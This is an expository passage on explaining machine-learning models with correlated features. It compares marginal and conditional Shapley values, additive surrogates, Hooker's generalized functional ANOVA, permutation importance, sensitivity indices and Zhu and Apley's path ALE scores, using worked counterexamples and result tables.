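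Frye and colleagues see this as evidence that marginal values can hide discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi instead warn that a conditional value may make a model appear to use a forbidden feature when it does not. As in the earlier lending example, the two values measure different things. A conditional value can reveal that predictions differ between men and women, but not whether the model uses sex or only features correlated with it.

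Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose. For a loan applicant, they recommend marginal values, which are true to the model. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced them one by one with their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking used marginal values than when it used conditional ones. For a linear score, this is almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal value equals the change caused by replacing it with its average.

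"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends conditional Shapley values, which it calls true to the data, for scientific discovery. Its experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The response was predicted with a lasso regression, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values also gave credit to genes that the regression had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

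Marginal values did about as well when Chen and colleagues switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. An analyst can therefore account for correlation by choosing a suitable model and still use an explanation with additive recovery. The conditional version is still widely used, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as standard.

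## Additive surrogate models and functional ANOVA

Shapley values divide up one prediction at a time. An additive surrogate model instead approximates the whole prediction function by a sum of one-feature curves. The best additive surrogate minimises

$$E\Big[\Big(f(X) - a_0 - \sum_j a_j(X_j)\Big)^2\Big]$$

over all constants $a_0$ and all centred curves $a_j$, with $X$ following the data distribution. In practice, an analyst fits an additive model to the predictions of $f$ for the rows of a data set, which is often called distillation. Fitting never requires $f$ at artificial feature combinations, so it involves no extrapolation.

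If $f$ is additive, its own terms reduce the surrogate's error to zero. The surrogate then returns these terms, up to additive constants, if the features are not redundant, meaning that no other sum of one-feature curves equals $f$ on the data. In the running example, $f = x_1 + x_2^2$, it returns $x_1$ and $x_2^2 - 1$.

With only two features, the surrogate also has additive recovery, because any term that does not involve $x_1$ is a function of $x_2$ alone and is included in the curve for $x_2$. With three features, a term that does not involve $x_1$ can be an interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$, which no sum of single-feature curves can reproduce.

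### A slope for an absent feature

Let $X_2$, $X_3$ and $E$ be independent standard normal variables, and let

$$X_1 = \frac{X_2X_3 + E}{\sqrt2}, \qquad f = x_2x_3.$$

The model does not use $x_1$, but $X_1$ has variance 1 and its covariance with $f$ is $1/\sqrt2$. $X_2$ and $X_3$ are uncorrelated with $f$ and with $X_1$. The best linear surrogate is therefore $0.71\,x_1$, which accounts for half of the variance of $f$.

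More flexible curves do not remove the problem. Given either $X_2$ or $X_3$, the product $X_2X_3$ has mean zero, so no curve in $x_2$ or $x_3$ helps predict it. Without a term for $x_1$, the best surrogate is the constant 0, with a mean squared error of 1. Adding $0.71\,x_1$ reduces the error to 0.5, so the best additive surrogate must have a non-zero term for $x_1$.

By symmetry, the best surrogate is the M curve of $x_1$, $E[X_2X_3\mid X_1=x_1]$, with flat curves for $x_2$ and $x_3$. The M curve rises from 0 at $x_1=0$ to about 0.5 at $x_1=1$ and 1.5 at $x_1=2$. An analyst would conclude that the model uses only $x_1$, when it actually uses only $x_2$ and $x_3$. Because the surrogate is linear in $f$, this sloping curve shows that it lacks additive recovery.

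### When summed PD curves are the best summary

Partial dependence (PD) gives three flat curves in this example. The flat curve is correct for $x_1$, but the sum of the curves reproduces none of the variance of $f$. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* shows that this conflict cannot arise if the features are independent, because the mean prediction plus the centred PD curves is then the best additive surrogate. Marginal and conditional averages agree in that case, so what remains of $f$ after subtracting the curves is uncorrelated with every function of a single feature.

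The proof fails for dependent features, and the product $f = x_1x_2$ shows by how much. With standard normal features and correlation $\rho$, the best additive surrogate has the curve

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_j^2-1)$$

for each feature. The other methods give multiples of the same parabola. The table compares them at correlation 0.9, adding the mean prediction to the two curves in each case.

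| Curves added up | Coefficient of $x_j^2-1$ | Share of variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0% |
| Accumulated local effects (ALE) | 0.45 | 98% |
| Marginal Shapley values, averaged at each $x_j$ | 0.45 | 98% |
| Best additive surrogate | 0.50 | 99% |
| M plots | 0.90 | 34% |

This may explain a result in the same paper, which rebuilt the predictions of four types of model by adding up curves in this way. Curves made from Shapley values did slightly worse than PD when features were independent, but did best on real data sets with dependent features. If features were independent, PD's accuracy would be the upper limit for any additive explanation, but on the 13 real data sets, 48% of the scores from other methods exceeded PD's.

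The paper also proposes a check for dependence. An analyst multiplies each PD curve by a coefficient, fits the coefficients by least squares and measures the improvement on held-out data. With independent features, the best coefficients are all 1, so a clear improvement suggests dependence, although noisy curves can also produce one. A lack of improvement is not evidence of independence, because the PD curves for $x_1x_2$ are flat whatever the correlation, and those for an additive $f$ are already exact.

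### PD, Shapley and distilled curves on real data

Tan and colleagues compared additive explanations of neural networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. They distilled each network into additive models made of trees or splines, and added up its PD curves and its averaged Shapley values. They used each explanation to predict the original outcomes. The first two rows show root mean squared error (lower is better), and the others show the area under the ROC curve in percent (higher is better), which measures how well the predictions rank cases.

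| Data set | Network | PD | Shapley | Distilled trees | Distilled trees with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Loans | 1.91 | 4.31 | 5.10 | 2.35 | 2.13 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 94.06 | 82.78 | 88.98 | 90.75 | 90.75 |
| Pneumonia | 82.18 | 82.15 | 82.31 | 82.24 | 82.23 |
| FICO credit data | 79.37 | 79.47 | 79.36 | 79.42 | 79.44 |

Distilled splines performed almost the same as distilled trees. Distillation had a large advantage on the loan data, but on the pneumonia and credit data all the methods did about as well as the network. For bike rentals, including interactions between pairs of features reduced the error from 0.98 to 0.60, a far larger difference than the choice of additive method made.

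A low error does not show that each curve describes its own feature. In the counterexample, the surrogate predicts better than PD because it attributes an interaction between the other two features to $x_1$. The scores also measure agreement with the outcomes rather than with the network, so an explanation could score well by correcting the network's mistakes.

Tan and colleagues also tested how correlation between features affects distilled curves. They doubled the recorded bike rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18, retrained the network and distilled it again. A bump appeared in the curve for temperature, as intended, but also in the curve for feeling temperature, which has a correlation of 0.988 with temperature. The retrained network may itself have used both features to fit the bump, in which case both curves should show it, so the result does not establish a fault in distillation.

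### Giving interactions their own terms

Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, is an additive decomposition with one term $f_S(x_S)$ for every set $S$ of features. If the features are independent, one can choose the terms to be uncorrelated with each other, so that their variances add up to the variance of $f$. This is generally impossible with dependent features. In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed a generalized version that minimises the squared error over all terms together, subject to a weaker condition called hierarchical orthogonality:

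$$E[f_S(X_S)\,g(X_T)] = 0 \quad\text{for every function } g \text{ and every } T\subsetneq S.$$

Each term must therefore be uncorrelated with every function that uses only some of its features. The error always reaches zero because the term for the full set of features can equal whatever the other terms leave over, so this lack of correlation alone determines how $f$ is split.

In the counterexample, $x_2x_3$ is uncorrelated with every function of $x_2$ and every function of $x_3$, so it qualifies as the term for that pair. Its correlation with $x_1$ does not matter because $x_1$ is not in the pair. The additive surrogate is stricter because the part it leaves out must be uncorrelated with every function of each single feature, including $x_1$. Hooker's decomposition and the additive surrogate give the same main effects when there are only two features, so the best-surrogate curves for $x_1x_2$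 in the table are also Hooker's main effects.

### Why absent features get zero

Suppose that $f$ does not involve $x_1$ and is decomposed using only the other features. Adding a zero term for every set that contains $x_1$ gives a decomposition that still sums to $f$ and satisfies hierarchical orthogonality, since zero is uncorrelated with everything. If only one decomposition satisfies this condition, every term that contains $x_1$ must be zero.

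The decomposition is also linear in $f$. Adding a term $B(x_{-1})$ that does not involve $x_1$ therefore leaves every term that contains $x_1$ unchanged, which proves additive recovery for both main effects and interactions. Exact recovery also holds because a centred function of $x_1$ alone satisfies the condition.

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, give conditions on the joint distribution under which the decomposition exists and is unique. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, use a simpler condition. The features must lie in a bounded box on which their joint density stays between two positive constants. This rules out data with empty corners, such as the diagonal strip in Apley and Zhu's simulation. The condition also doesn't cover the normal distributions in the counterexample,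 because they are unbounded, but one can check the orthogonality of $x_2x_3$ directly.

*Interaction Decomposition of a Prediction Function* (Iwasawa and Matsumori, 2024) states that Hooker's version does not guarantee recovery even for additive functions. It cites a remark by Apley and Zhu, but that remark is about decompositions that require main effects to be uncorrelated. Those decompositions fail for $x_1+x_2$ when the features are correlated, because the correct main effects are then correlated too. Hooker's condition restricts only pairs of terms where one term's feature set contains the other's, so it allows correlated main effects, and his version returns $x_1$ and $x_2$ after centring.

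### Minimality

Frances Kuo and colleagues studied a related property, minimality, in *On Decompositions of Multivariate Functions* (2010). A minimal decomposition introduces no unnecessary terms. If $f$ can be written without any term that contains all the features in a set $S$, the decomposition has no such term either. When $S$ is a single feature, this means that a feature absent from $f$ receives no main effect and no interactions. For a decomposition that is linear in $f$, minimality implies additive recovery.

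Langbein and colleagues note that the decomposition based on marginal averaging is minimal. With three features, its term for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is

$$E\left[f(x_1,x_2,X_3) - f(x_1,X_2,X_3) - f(X_1,x_2,X_3) + f(X_1,X_2,X_3)\right].$$

Any part of $f$ that lacks $x_1$ or $x_2$ cancels inside the brackets, as in second-order ALE effects. Hooker's decomposition is also minimal, because one can write $f$ without the unnecessary terms and decompose each part separately.

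Minimality does not prevent an interaction term from depending on only one feature. Iwasawa and Matsumori's example is $f=x_1x_2x_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X_2$ equals $X_1$ plus independent noise with mean 0. The marginal term for $x_1$ and $x_3$ is then $-x_3$. They correct this by taking the joint PD function of $x_1$ and $x_3$ and subtracting that function's own main effects instead of those of $f$. In the example, the joint PD function is zero, so the corrected term is zero.

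Decompositions built from conditional expectations, whose main effects are M curves, are not minimal. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, derive the terms for a linear function of two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$. For $f=b_2x_2$, they are

$$f_1=\rho b_2x_1,\qquad f_2=b_2x_2,\qquad f_{12}=-\rho b_2x_1.$$

The absent feature $x_1$ receives a main effect, which the joint term cancels. Owen and Prieur call this construction the "Stone-Hooker ANOVA", although it lacks hierarchical orthogonality, which they present as an alternative. A reader who sees Hooker's name therefore has to check which decomposition a paper uses.

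Conditional averaging does not cause this failure by itself. Iwasawa and Matsumori construct another decomposition by choosing a reference value $r$, such as the mean of $x_1$, and computing

$$E\left[f(x_1,X_{-1}) - f(r,X_{-1})\mid X_1=x_1\right].$$

In this method, as in ALE, terms that do not involve the feature cancel before averaging. In the running example, the result for $x_1$ is $x_1-r$ at every correlation. Unlike ALE, this method changes $x_1$ all the way to $r$ in each case, so it may extrapolate when $x_1$ is far from $r$.

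### The cost of a full decomposition

The functional ANOVA decomposition of a function of 20 features has more than a million terms. With Hooker's method, an analyst also has to estimate the joint density of the features and solve for the terms together, whereas each ALE or PD curve can be computed separately.

Ferrere and colleagues simplify the calculation with building blocks that satisfy the orthogonality condition automatically. Suppose that every feature lies between $-1$ and 1. For a set $S$, each block is, up to a constant factor,

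$$\frac{\prod_{j\in S}\phi_{m_j}(x_j)}{p_S(x_S)},$$

where $p_S$ is the joint density of the features in $S$, and the $\phi_m$ are Legendre polynomials, each of which integrates to zero over its feature's range. To check orthogonality, multiply a block by a function $g$ of only some of the features in $S$, and average. The density in the average cancels $p_S$, and $g$ does not depend on at least one feature in $S$. Integrating that feature's polynomial gives zero. Estimating the decomposition then becomes a regression of the predictions on these blocks.

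The regression still needs a cut-off for which terms to include. With five polynomials per feature, the main effects and pairs require 741 coefficients for 8 features and 81,406 for 81 features. The paper's superconductor data has 81 features but only 21,263 rows. An earlier paper, *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013), uses greedy algorithms to choose building blocks.

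Dropping the higher-order terms can bring back the original problem. A regression with only main effects estimates the best additive surrogate, which lacks additive recovery. Including pairwise interactions protects against foreign terms that are sums of main effects and pairwise interactions, but not against all others. For example, let $f=x_2x_3x_4$ and $X_1=(X_2X_3X_4+E)/\sqrt2$, where $X_2$, $X_3$, $X_4$ and $E$ are independent standard normal variables. No function of only two of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ helps predict $f$, so the best fit with pairwise interactions must use $x_1$.

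Ferrere and colleagues kept only main effects for every model they decomposed on the census and superconductor data. These fits reproduced 86% to 94% of the variance in the predictions. The theorem about absent features does not cover these fits, because interactions among other features may have affected the curves.

The paper also tests a function that depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not on a third feature, $x_3$. All the methods correctly gave $x_3$ almost no effect, and the test did not distinguish the new estimator from the existing methods. The features had correlations below one third, so the test provides little evidence about strong dependence.

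### Maximum interpretation decomposition

*midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) presents an R package for maximum interpretation decomposition (MID), whose definition includes a limit on the number of features in each term. The analyst chooses this limit, the order $m$, which is usually 1 or 2. MID then finds the terms within the limit whose sum is closest to $f$, and requires each term to average zero given any smaller set of its own features. This constraint is equivalent to hierarchical orthogonality.

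The uninterpreted variation ratio measures how much MID leaves out. It is the squared error of the fit divided by the variance of the predictions. In the counterexample, order 1 gives the additive surrogate, which has a misleading curve for $x_1$ and a ratio somewhat below 0.5. Order 2 recovers $x_2x_3$ with no term for $x_1$ and a ratio of zero. If the features are not redundant, a ratio of zero rules out this kind of error. A large ratio means that omitted interactions may have entered other terms.

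If several decompositions fit equally well, MID chooses the one whose terms have the smallest total mean square. For example, if $f=x_1$ and $x_2$ equals $x_1$ in every row, MID gives each feature half of the effect, although $x_2$ is absent from $f$. No method that uses only the predictions for the observed rows could identify which feature the model uses.

### Oblique projections in neural networks

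*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) uses a neural network's internal activations to separate the contributions of its features. The last layer of many networks is linear, so each prediction is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. To explain $x_k$, the method passes the data through the network twice, first with every other feature set to a baseline such as zero, and then with only $x_k$ set to its baseline. It then regresses the network's ordinary predictions on both sets of activations and keeps the part that belongs to $x_k$. This is an oblique projection that sends to zero everything the activations from the second pass can reproduce.

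This handles the counterexample correctly. If the network computes $x_2x_3$, setting $x_1$ to its baseline does not change the prediction, so the activations without $x_1$ fully reproduce the prediction and $x_1$ receives an attribution of zero. The same reasoning shows that the method recovers an additive feature exactly, provided that the two sets of activations do not overlap, meaning that no non-zero combination of one is also a combination of the other.

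Additive recovery is less certain when $x_k$ interacts with other features. A network that computes an extra foreign term may have extra activations, which enter the regression and can change how it divides the interaction, even though the foreign term itself goes to zero. The flat-curve test would not detect this, because the projection depends on the network and the method as a whole is not linear in $f$.

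On a synthetic benchmark with known component functions, the method scored 0.989 for reproducing them, compared with 0.966 for Kernel SHAP and 0.922 for Integrated Gradients, which attributes predictions by accumulating gradients along a path from a baseline. Caicedo and colleagues write that their method avoids the extrapolation of PD plots, but setting every feature except $x_k$ to zero may also produce an input far from the data. The curve for $x_k$ then depends on how the network behaves there.

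## Variable importance scores

Effect curves require a plot for every feature, so analysts comparing dozens of features often prefer a single number for each that measures how strongly the predictions depend on it. In Zhu and Apley's version of additive recovery for these scores, the score of an additive feature depends only on its own term, $f_j(X_j)$.

An effect curve can have additive recovery even if terms that don't involve $X_j$ shift it by a constant. A score is a single number, so allowing such a shift would let every score satisfy the property. In the sense used so far, a score therefore has additive recovery only if adding a function $B$ of the remaining features to the prediction function leaves the score unchanged. For additive features, Zhu and Apley's version is stricter, because the score must also not depend on how $X_j$ is correlated with the other features.

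They also want two scores per feature, one for its main effect and one for its total effect, which includes its interactions. The total score should never be smaller than the main-effect score, and the two should be equal only if the feature enters the prediction function additively.

### The conflict with variance sharing

Zhu and Apley leave off their list the seemingly natural requirement that the scores divide the variance of the predictions among the features, because it conflicts with additive recovery. Suppose that $f = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$ and that each score depends only on its own term. If the correlation between the features changes while each feature keeps its own distribution, neither score can change. But the variance of $f$ does change in general, so the scores cannot always add up to it.

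For $f = b(x_1+x_2)$ with standard normal features and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the prediction is $2b^2(1+\rho)$. At $\rho = -0.95$ the variance is $0.1\,b^2$, and by symmetry each feature's share is $0.05\,b^2$. But raising either feature by one unit changes the prediction by $b$ at any correlation. Under additive recovery, each feature's score is $b^2$. Zhu and Apley consider the small shares especially misleading if someone may later control the two features separately, which would break the correlation.

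Variance sharing is useful to an engineer tracing the sources of uncertainty in an output. At a correlation near $-1$, the two features offset each other and the prediction hardly varies, so the engineer has little to explain. But it is hard to divide the variance sensibly when features are dependent. Giving each additive term its covariance with $f$ yields shares that add up to the variance, but a share can be negative. For $f = x_1 - 2x_2$ at correlation 0.9, $x_1$ would get $-0.8$.

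Owen and Prieur propose Shapley values instead in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, with the variance explained by a set of features as the value function. The resulting scores, called Shapley effects, cannot be negative, since knowing more features never reduces the variance explained. They also add up to the variance, which is 1.4 in the example, with 0.415 for $x_1$ and 0.985 for $x_2$. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) names these two properties as the method's main advantages.

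The drawback is that features absent from the model can receive credit. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) uses the model $x_1 + 6x_2 + 4x_3$ and a fourth feature that is correlated with $x_2$ but absent from the formula. The paper scores how much each feature matters for whether the output exceeds 16, and the fourth feature's score rises as its correlation with $x_2$ approaches 1 or $-1$. Its ordinary Shapley effect rises in the same way. At correlation 0.9, that effect is 14.6 of the total variance of 53, almost as much as the 16 for $x_3$.

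### Existing scores on a linear model

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error increases. Shuffling the whole column amounts to marginal averaging and creates unrealistic combinations of features. The conditional version shuffles values only among rows whose other features are similar.

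Sensitivity analysis, a field that studies computer simulations, has two related scores. The main index is $\operatorname{Var}(E[f\mid X_j])$, the variance of the M curve. The total index is $E[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid X_{-j})]$, the average variance of $f$ that remains once all other features are known.

Zhu and Apley derive most of these scores for $f = \beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\beta_3x_3$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ have correlation $\rho$ and $X_3$ is independent of both. All features are standard normal, and the permutation scores use squared error. In the table, $\beta_2=1$ throughout, and $\beta_1=1$ except in the last column, where $\beta_1=0$.

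| Score of $x_1$ | Formula | $\rho=0.9$ | $\rho=-0.9$ | $x_1$ absent, $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal permutation | $2\beta_1^2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | $2\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)$ | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Total sensitivity index | $\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)$ | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Main sensitivity index | $(\beta_1+\rho\beta_2)^2$ | 3.61 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Shapley effect | $\beta_1^2(1-\tfrac12\rho^2)+\rho\beta_1\beta_2+\tfrac12\rho^2\beta_2^2$ | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
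| Variance of the ALE curve | $\beta_1^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The main index and the Shapley effect depend on $\beta_2$, so they lack additive recovery. The total index has this property because a function of the remaining features is constant once those features are known, so it adds nothing to the variance. But the total index fails Zhu and Apley's stricter requirement because it shrinks towards zero as the correlation grows. If $\beta_3 = 0.5$, the total index of $x_3$ is 0.25, which is higher than that of $x_1$ when the correlation is 0.9, although $x_3$'s coefficient is half as large.

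Marginal permutation gives the right ranking here, but the formula assumes that the model's errors are pure noise. Suppose the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise and a faulty model computes $x_1 + 0.5x_2$. At correlation 0.9, the permutation score of $x_1$ falls from 2 to 1.1, because shuffling $x_1$ also removes its correlation with the model's error, $0.5x_2$. So the loss-based score lacks additive recovery when the outcome stays fixed. Averaging the squared change in the model's predictions avoids this, since $0.5x_2$ cancels from every change.

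### The case for conditional scores

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, recommend conditional permutation over marginal permutation because marginal permutation requires the model to extrapolate. The 2019 version of the paper illustrates the problem with an outcome that depends only on $x_1$, plus noise, and a second feature $x_2$ that is correlated with $x_1$. In a random forest, poor extrapolation inflates the importance of $x_2$. When 100 neural networks were trained on such data, their predictions varied much more from one network to another outside the data than inside it.

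The 2019 version compares conditional permutation with three scores that refit the model: one without the feature, one after shuffling it, and one after replacing it with values drawn from its conditional distribution. In simulations, all four scores ranked the features the same way, up to random variation. For linear models fitted by least squares, all four scores estimate the same quantity, apart from a factor of two. In the example above, that quantity is $\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)$.

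These scores measure how much worse predictions become without the feature's own information. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ have correlation 0.9 and both coefficients equal 1, dropping $x_1$ and refitting raises the squared error by only 0.19, because $x_2$ contains most of the same information. This is useful to know if measuring $x_1$ is expensive. But dropping both features raises the error by 3.8, so an analyst who discards every feature with a low score may lose most of the model's accuracy.

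Hooker and his co-authors call this the compensation effect. For a linear model, one can remove it by dividing the score by $1-\rho^2$, the share of the feature's variance that the other features do not explain. For other models the correction is not exact, and in the 2019 version they consider the most reliable check to be removing pairs of features together.

The paper's real-data example is a random forest that predicts the logarithm of hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when it was shuffled in the fitted forest and low when the forest was refitted after shuffling. The paper warns that an analyst screening features by the forest's own score might keep temperature instead of the year. Temperature probably ranked low after refitting because another feature, feeling temperature, is almost a copy of it. The low rank shows that a new forest can predict well without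 temperature, but not how much the original forest used it.

Zhu and Apley reject refitting for this reason. They want to explain the existing model, and they consider underestimating a feature's importance as serious a problem as extrapolating.

### Joining local effects into paths

The variance of the ALE curve is a main-effect score that satisfies their requirement, but it can miss interactions entirely. For $f=x_1x_2$ with independent features of mean zero, both ALE curves are flat and both scores are zero. Path ALE, the method they propose for total effects, keeps the local effects of different cases apart:

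1. Divide the range of $x_1$ into $K$ bins with equal numbers of rows. For each row, compute the change in prediction between the two edges of its bin, as for an ALE curve.
2. Take one of these differences from each bin and add them up from left to right, which gives one curve. Do the same with the unused differences until there are $n/K$ curves.
3. Shift each curve so that it is zero at a common point near the middle of the data, chosen to make the final score as small as possible.
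4. Take the variance of the heights over all curves and all values of $x_1$ in the data.

The six rows from the hand calculation of ALE, two in each of three bins, show the effect. For $x_1 + x_2^2$ every difference was 1, so both curves are identical and the total score equals the main score. Adding $x_1x_2$ changes each difference to $1+x_2$. In the next table, the smaller differences form one curve and the larger ones form another, and both curves are shifted to zero at $x_1=1$.

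| Right edge of bin | Differences | Curve from smaller differences | Curve from larger differences | Average (ALE curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The six heights have variance 2.89, while the ALE curve has variance 2.72. The gap of 0.17 comes from the spread between the curves and therefore from the interaction.

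The term $x_2^2$ does not affect any of this, because it cancels from every difference before the method joins them. This cancellation proves additive recovery, even though path ALE is not linear in $f$.

### Two theorems and the problem of noise

There are many ways to join the differences. The quantile version sorts them within each bin and joins those of equal rank, as in the example. Zhu and Apley prove in their first theorem that this version's total score is at least the main score, and that the two are equal only if $x_j$ enters additively, when both are $\operatorname{Var}[f_j(X_j)]$. Their second theorem extends this result to any other way of joining, provided that at each value of $x_j$ the cases on the curves follow the conditional distribution of the remaining features.

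Both proofs split a variance in two. Let $g(x_j, U)$ be the height at $x_j$ of a randomly chosen curve $U$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}[g(X_j,U)] = \operatorname{Var}\big[E[g(X_j,U)\mid X_j]\big] + E\big[\operatorname{Var}[g(X_j,U)\mid X_j]\big].$$

Averaging the curves at each $x_j$ gives the ALE curve up to a constant, so the first part is the main score. The second part is zero only if all the curves coincide, which means $x_j$ has the same local effect in every case with a given value of $x_j$. The conclusion that $x_j$ enters additively therefore holds only where there are data.

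The theorems apply to $f$ itself, including any roughness left over from training. Suppose $f$ is additive except for random noise, which gives each difference an independent error of standard deviation $s$. The quantile version joins the lowest errors from every bin into one curve and the highest into another. After 25 bins, the spread between the curves is $25s$. Joining the differences without regard to size would give a spread of only $5s$, because the errors partly cancel.

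The connected version joins cases that resemble each other instead of sorting them by size. It splits the rows of all bins at once on one of the remaining features, at the median within each bin. It chooses the feature that gives the largest gap in average local effect between the two halves, so it tends to pick one that interacts with $x_j$. It repeats this until each group contains one row per bin, and these rows form a path. Foreign terms cannot affect the paths, since the splits use only the data and the differences.

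### Simulations and bike rentals

Zhu and Apley repeated the neural-network simulation from the section on correlated features, this time with 100 data sets of 200 points each. The true standard deviations of the two terms, $x_1$ and $x_2^2$, are 0.29 and 0.30. The table gives the square roots of the scores, averaged over the data sets, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Data set with the largest gap |
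|---|---|---|---|
| Connected path ALE | 0.289 (0.034) | 0.308 (0.031) | 0.202 and 0.379 |
| Marginal permutation | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.201 and 0.930 |
| Marginal Shapley | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.689 and 0.005 |

Zhu and Apley write that the averages of all methods are close to the truth, but the averages for permutation are 14% and 19% too high. The permutation score contains a factor of 2, so the correct square roots are 0.41 and 0.43. The variation between data sets is a larger problem. In the worst case, Shapley values attributed almost everything to $x_1$.

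A larger simulation had 10,000 rows and four features, with a correlation of 0.9 between $x_2$ and $x_3$. The true function has an additive term for each of the first three features and an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$, all with equal variance, and does not depend on the fourth feature. The next table shows the results for a random forest, again as square roots, with the permutation scores divided by $\sqrt2$ to make them comparable. The second column gives the standard deviation of all terms of the true function that contain the feature.

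| Feature | True function | Connected path ALE | Quantile path ALE | Marginal permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.63 | 1.69 | 2.17 | 1.62 |
| $x_2$ | 1.63 | 1.65 | 2.14 | 1.32 |
| $x_3$ | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.77 | 1.42 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For the forest, permutation wrongly ranks $x_3$ above $x_2$, and marginal Shapley values rank it above $x_1$ as well. The quantile version keeps the right order but inflates every score. For a neural network, every method ranks the features correctly. Both models explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, but the forest was much less accurate on test data with independent features.

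These experiments measure how well each method matches the terms of the true function, a standard that already assumes additive recovery. Zhu and Apley left out conditional scores, which they consider unsuitable, so the results give no evidence on how well those scores perform at the task they are meant for.

Their real-data example is a neural network that predicts the logarithm of hourly bike rentals in a dataset covering 17,333 hours. The hour of the day has by far the highest score with every method. The working-day indicator has a main score of only 0.09, but its total score of 0.56 is the second highest. The gap comes mostly from an interaction with the hour, since the rush-hour peaks disappear on days off. Permutation also ranks this feature second, while Shapley values, which include only part of each interaction, rank it fourth.

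On a laptop, the quantile version took less than a second per feature and the connected version took two to three seconds. Permutation with 50 repetitions took between 10 seconds and a minute, and Shapley values took 12 to 40 minutes.

### Flat curves and absent features

A feature that does not appear in $f$ has a flat ALE curve. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ask whether, conversely, a zero result implies that the feature is irrelevant. This inference fails for ALE and partial dependence (PD) because opposite effects can cancel in the average, as in the product $x_1x_2$ above. The paper describes PD as identifying its target exactly, but only because it defines that target as a flat PD curve.

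The answer also depends on what "irrelevant" means. In one of their examples, $X_2=X_1$ and $f=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$. Each feature is redundant once the other is known, so both have a total sensitivity index of zero. But $f$ changes when either input changes, and each ALE curve has variance $\tfrac14$. The model $f=x_2$ would make the same predictions on all the data, but the ALE score of $x_1$ would then be zero. So the ALE score, like marginal Shapley values, depends on which of several equivalent formulas the model uses.

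Raskutti and colleagues also simulated outcomes that depend on pairs of nearly identical features. With 500 rows, dropping one feature and refitting barely changed the error, and the relevant features scored as low as 12 irrelevant ones. Marginal permutation gave high scores to both members of each pair, but this was an easy test because they applied it to the true function, which extrapolates perfectly.

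Definitions of fairness differ in the same way. The lender's model from the opening section uses income but not age, so it satisfies a rule that changing an applicant's age must not change the score. But it violates demographic parity, which requires scores to be statistically independent of age.

A total path ALE score of zero is better evidence that a feature has no effect than a flat curve is, because local effects of opposite sign increase the variance instead of cancelling. In the earlier function $0.2x_1 - 5x_2 + 10x_2\cdot 1[x_3>0]$, both the ALE curve of $x_3$ and the spread of its derivatives were zero, but the quantile version of path ALE gives $x_3$ a score of about 17. If the true score is zero, every local effect is zero wherever there are data. The feature may still change predictions where there are none, such as in the corners of the feature space that two correlated features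 leave empty.
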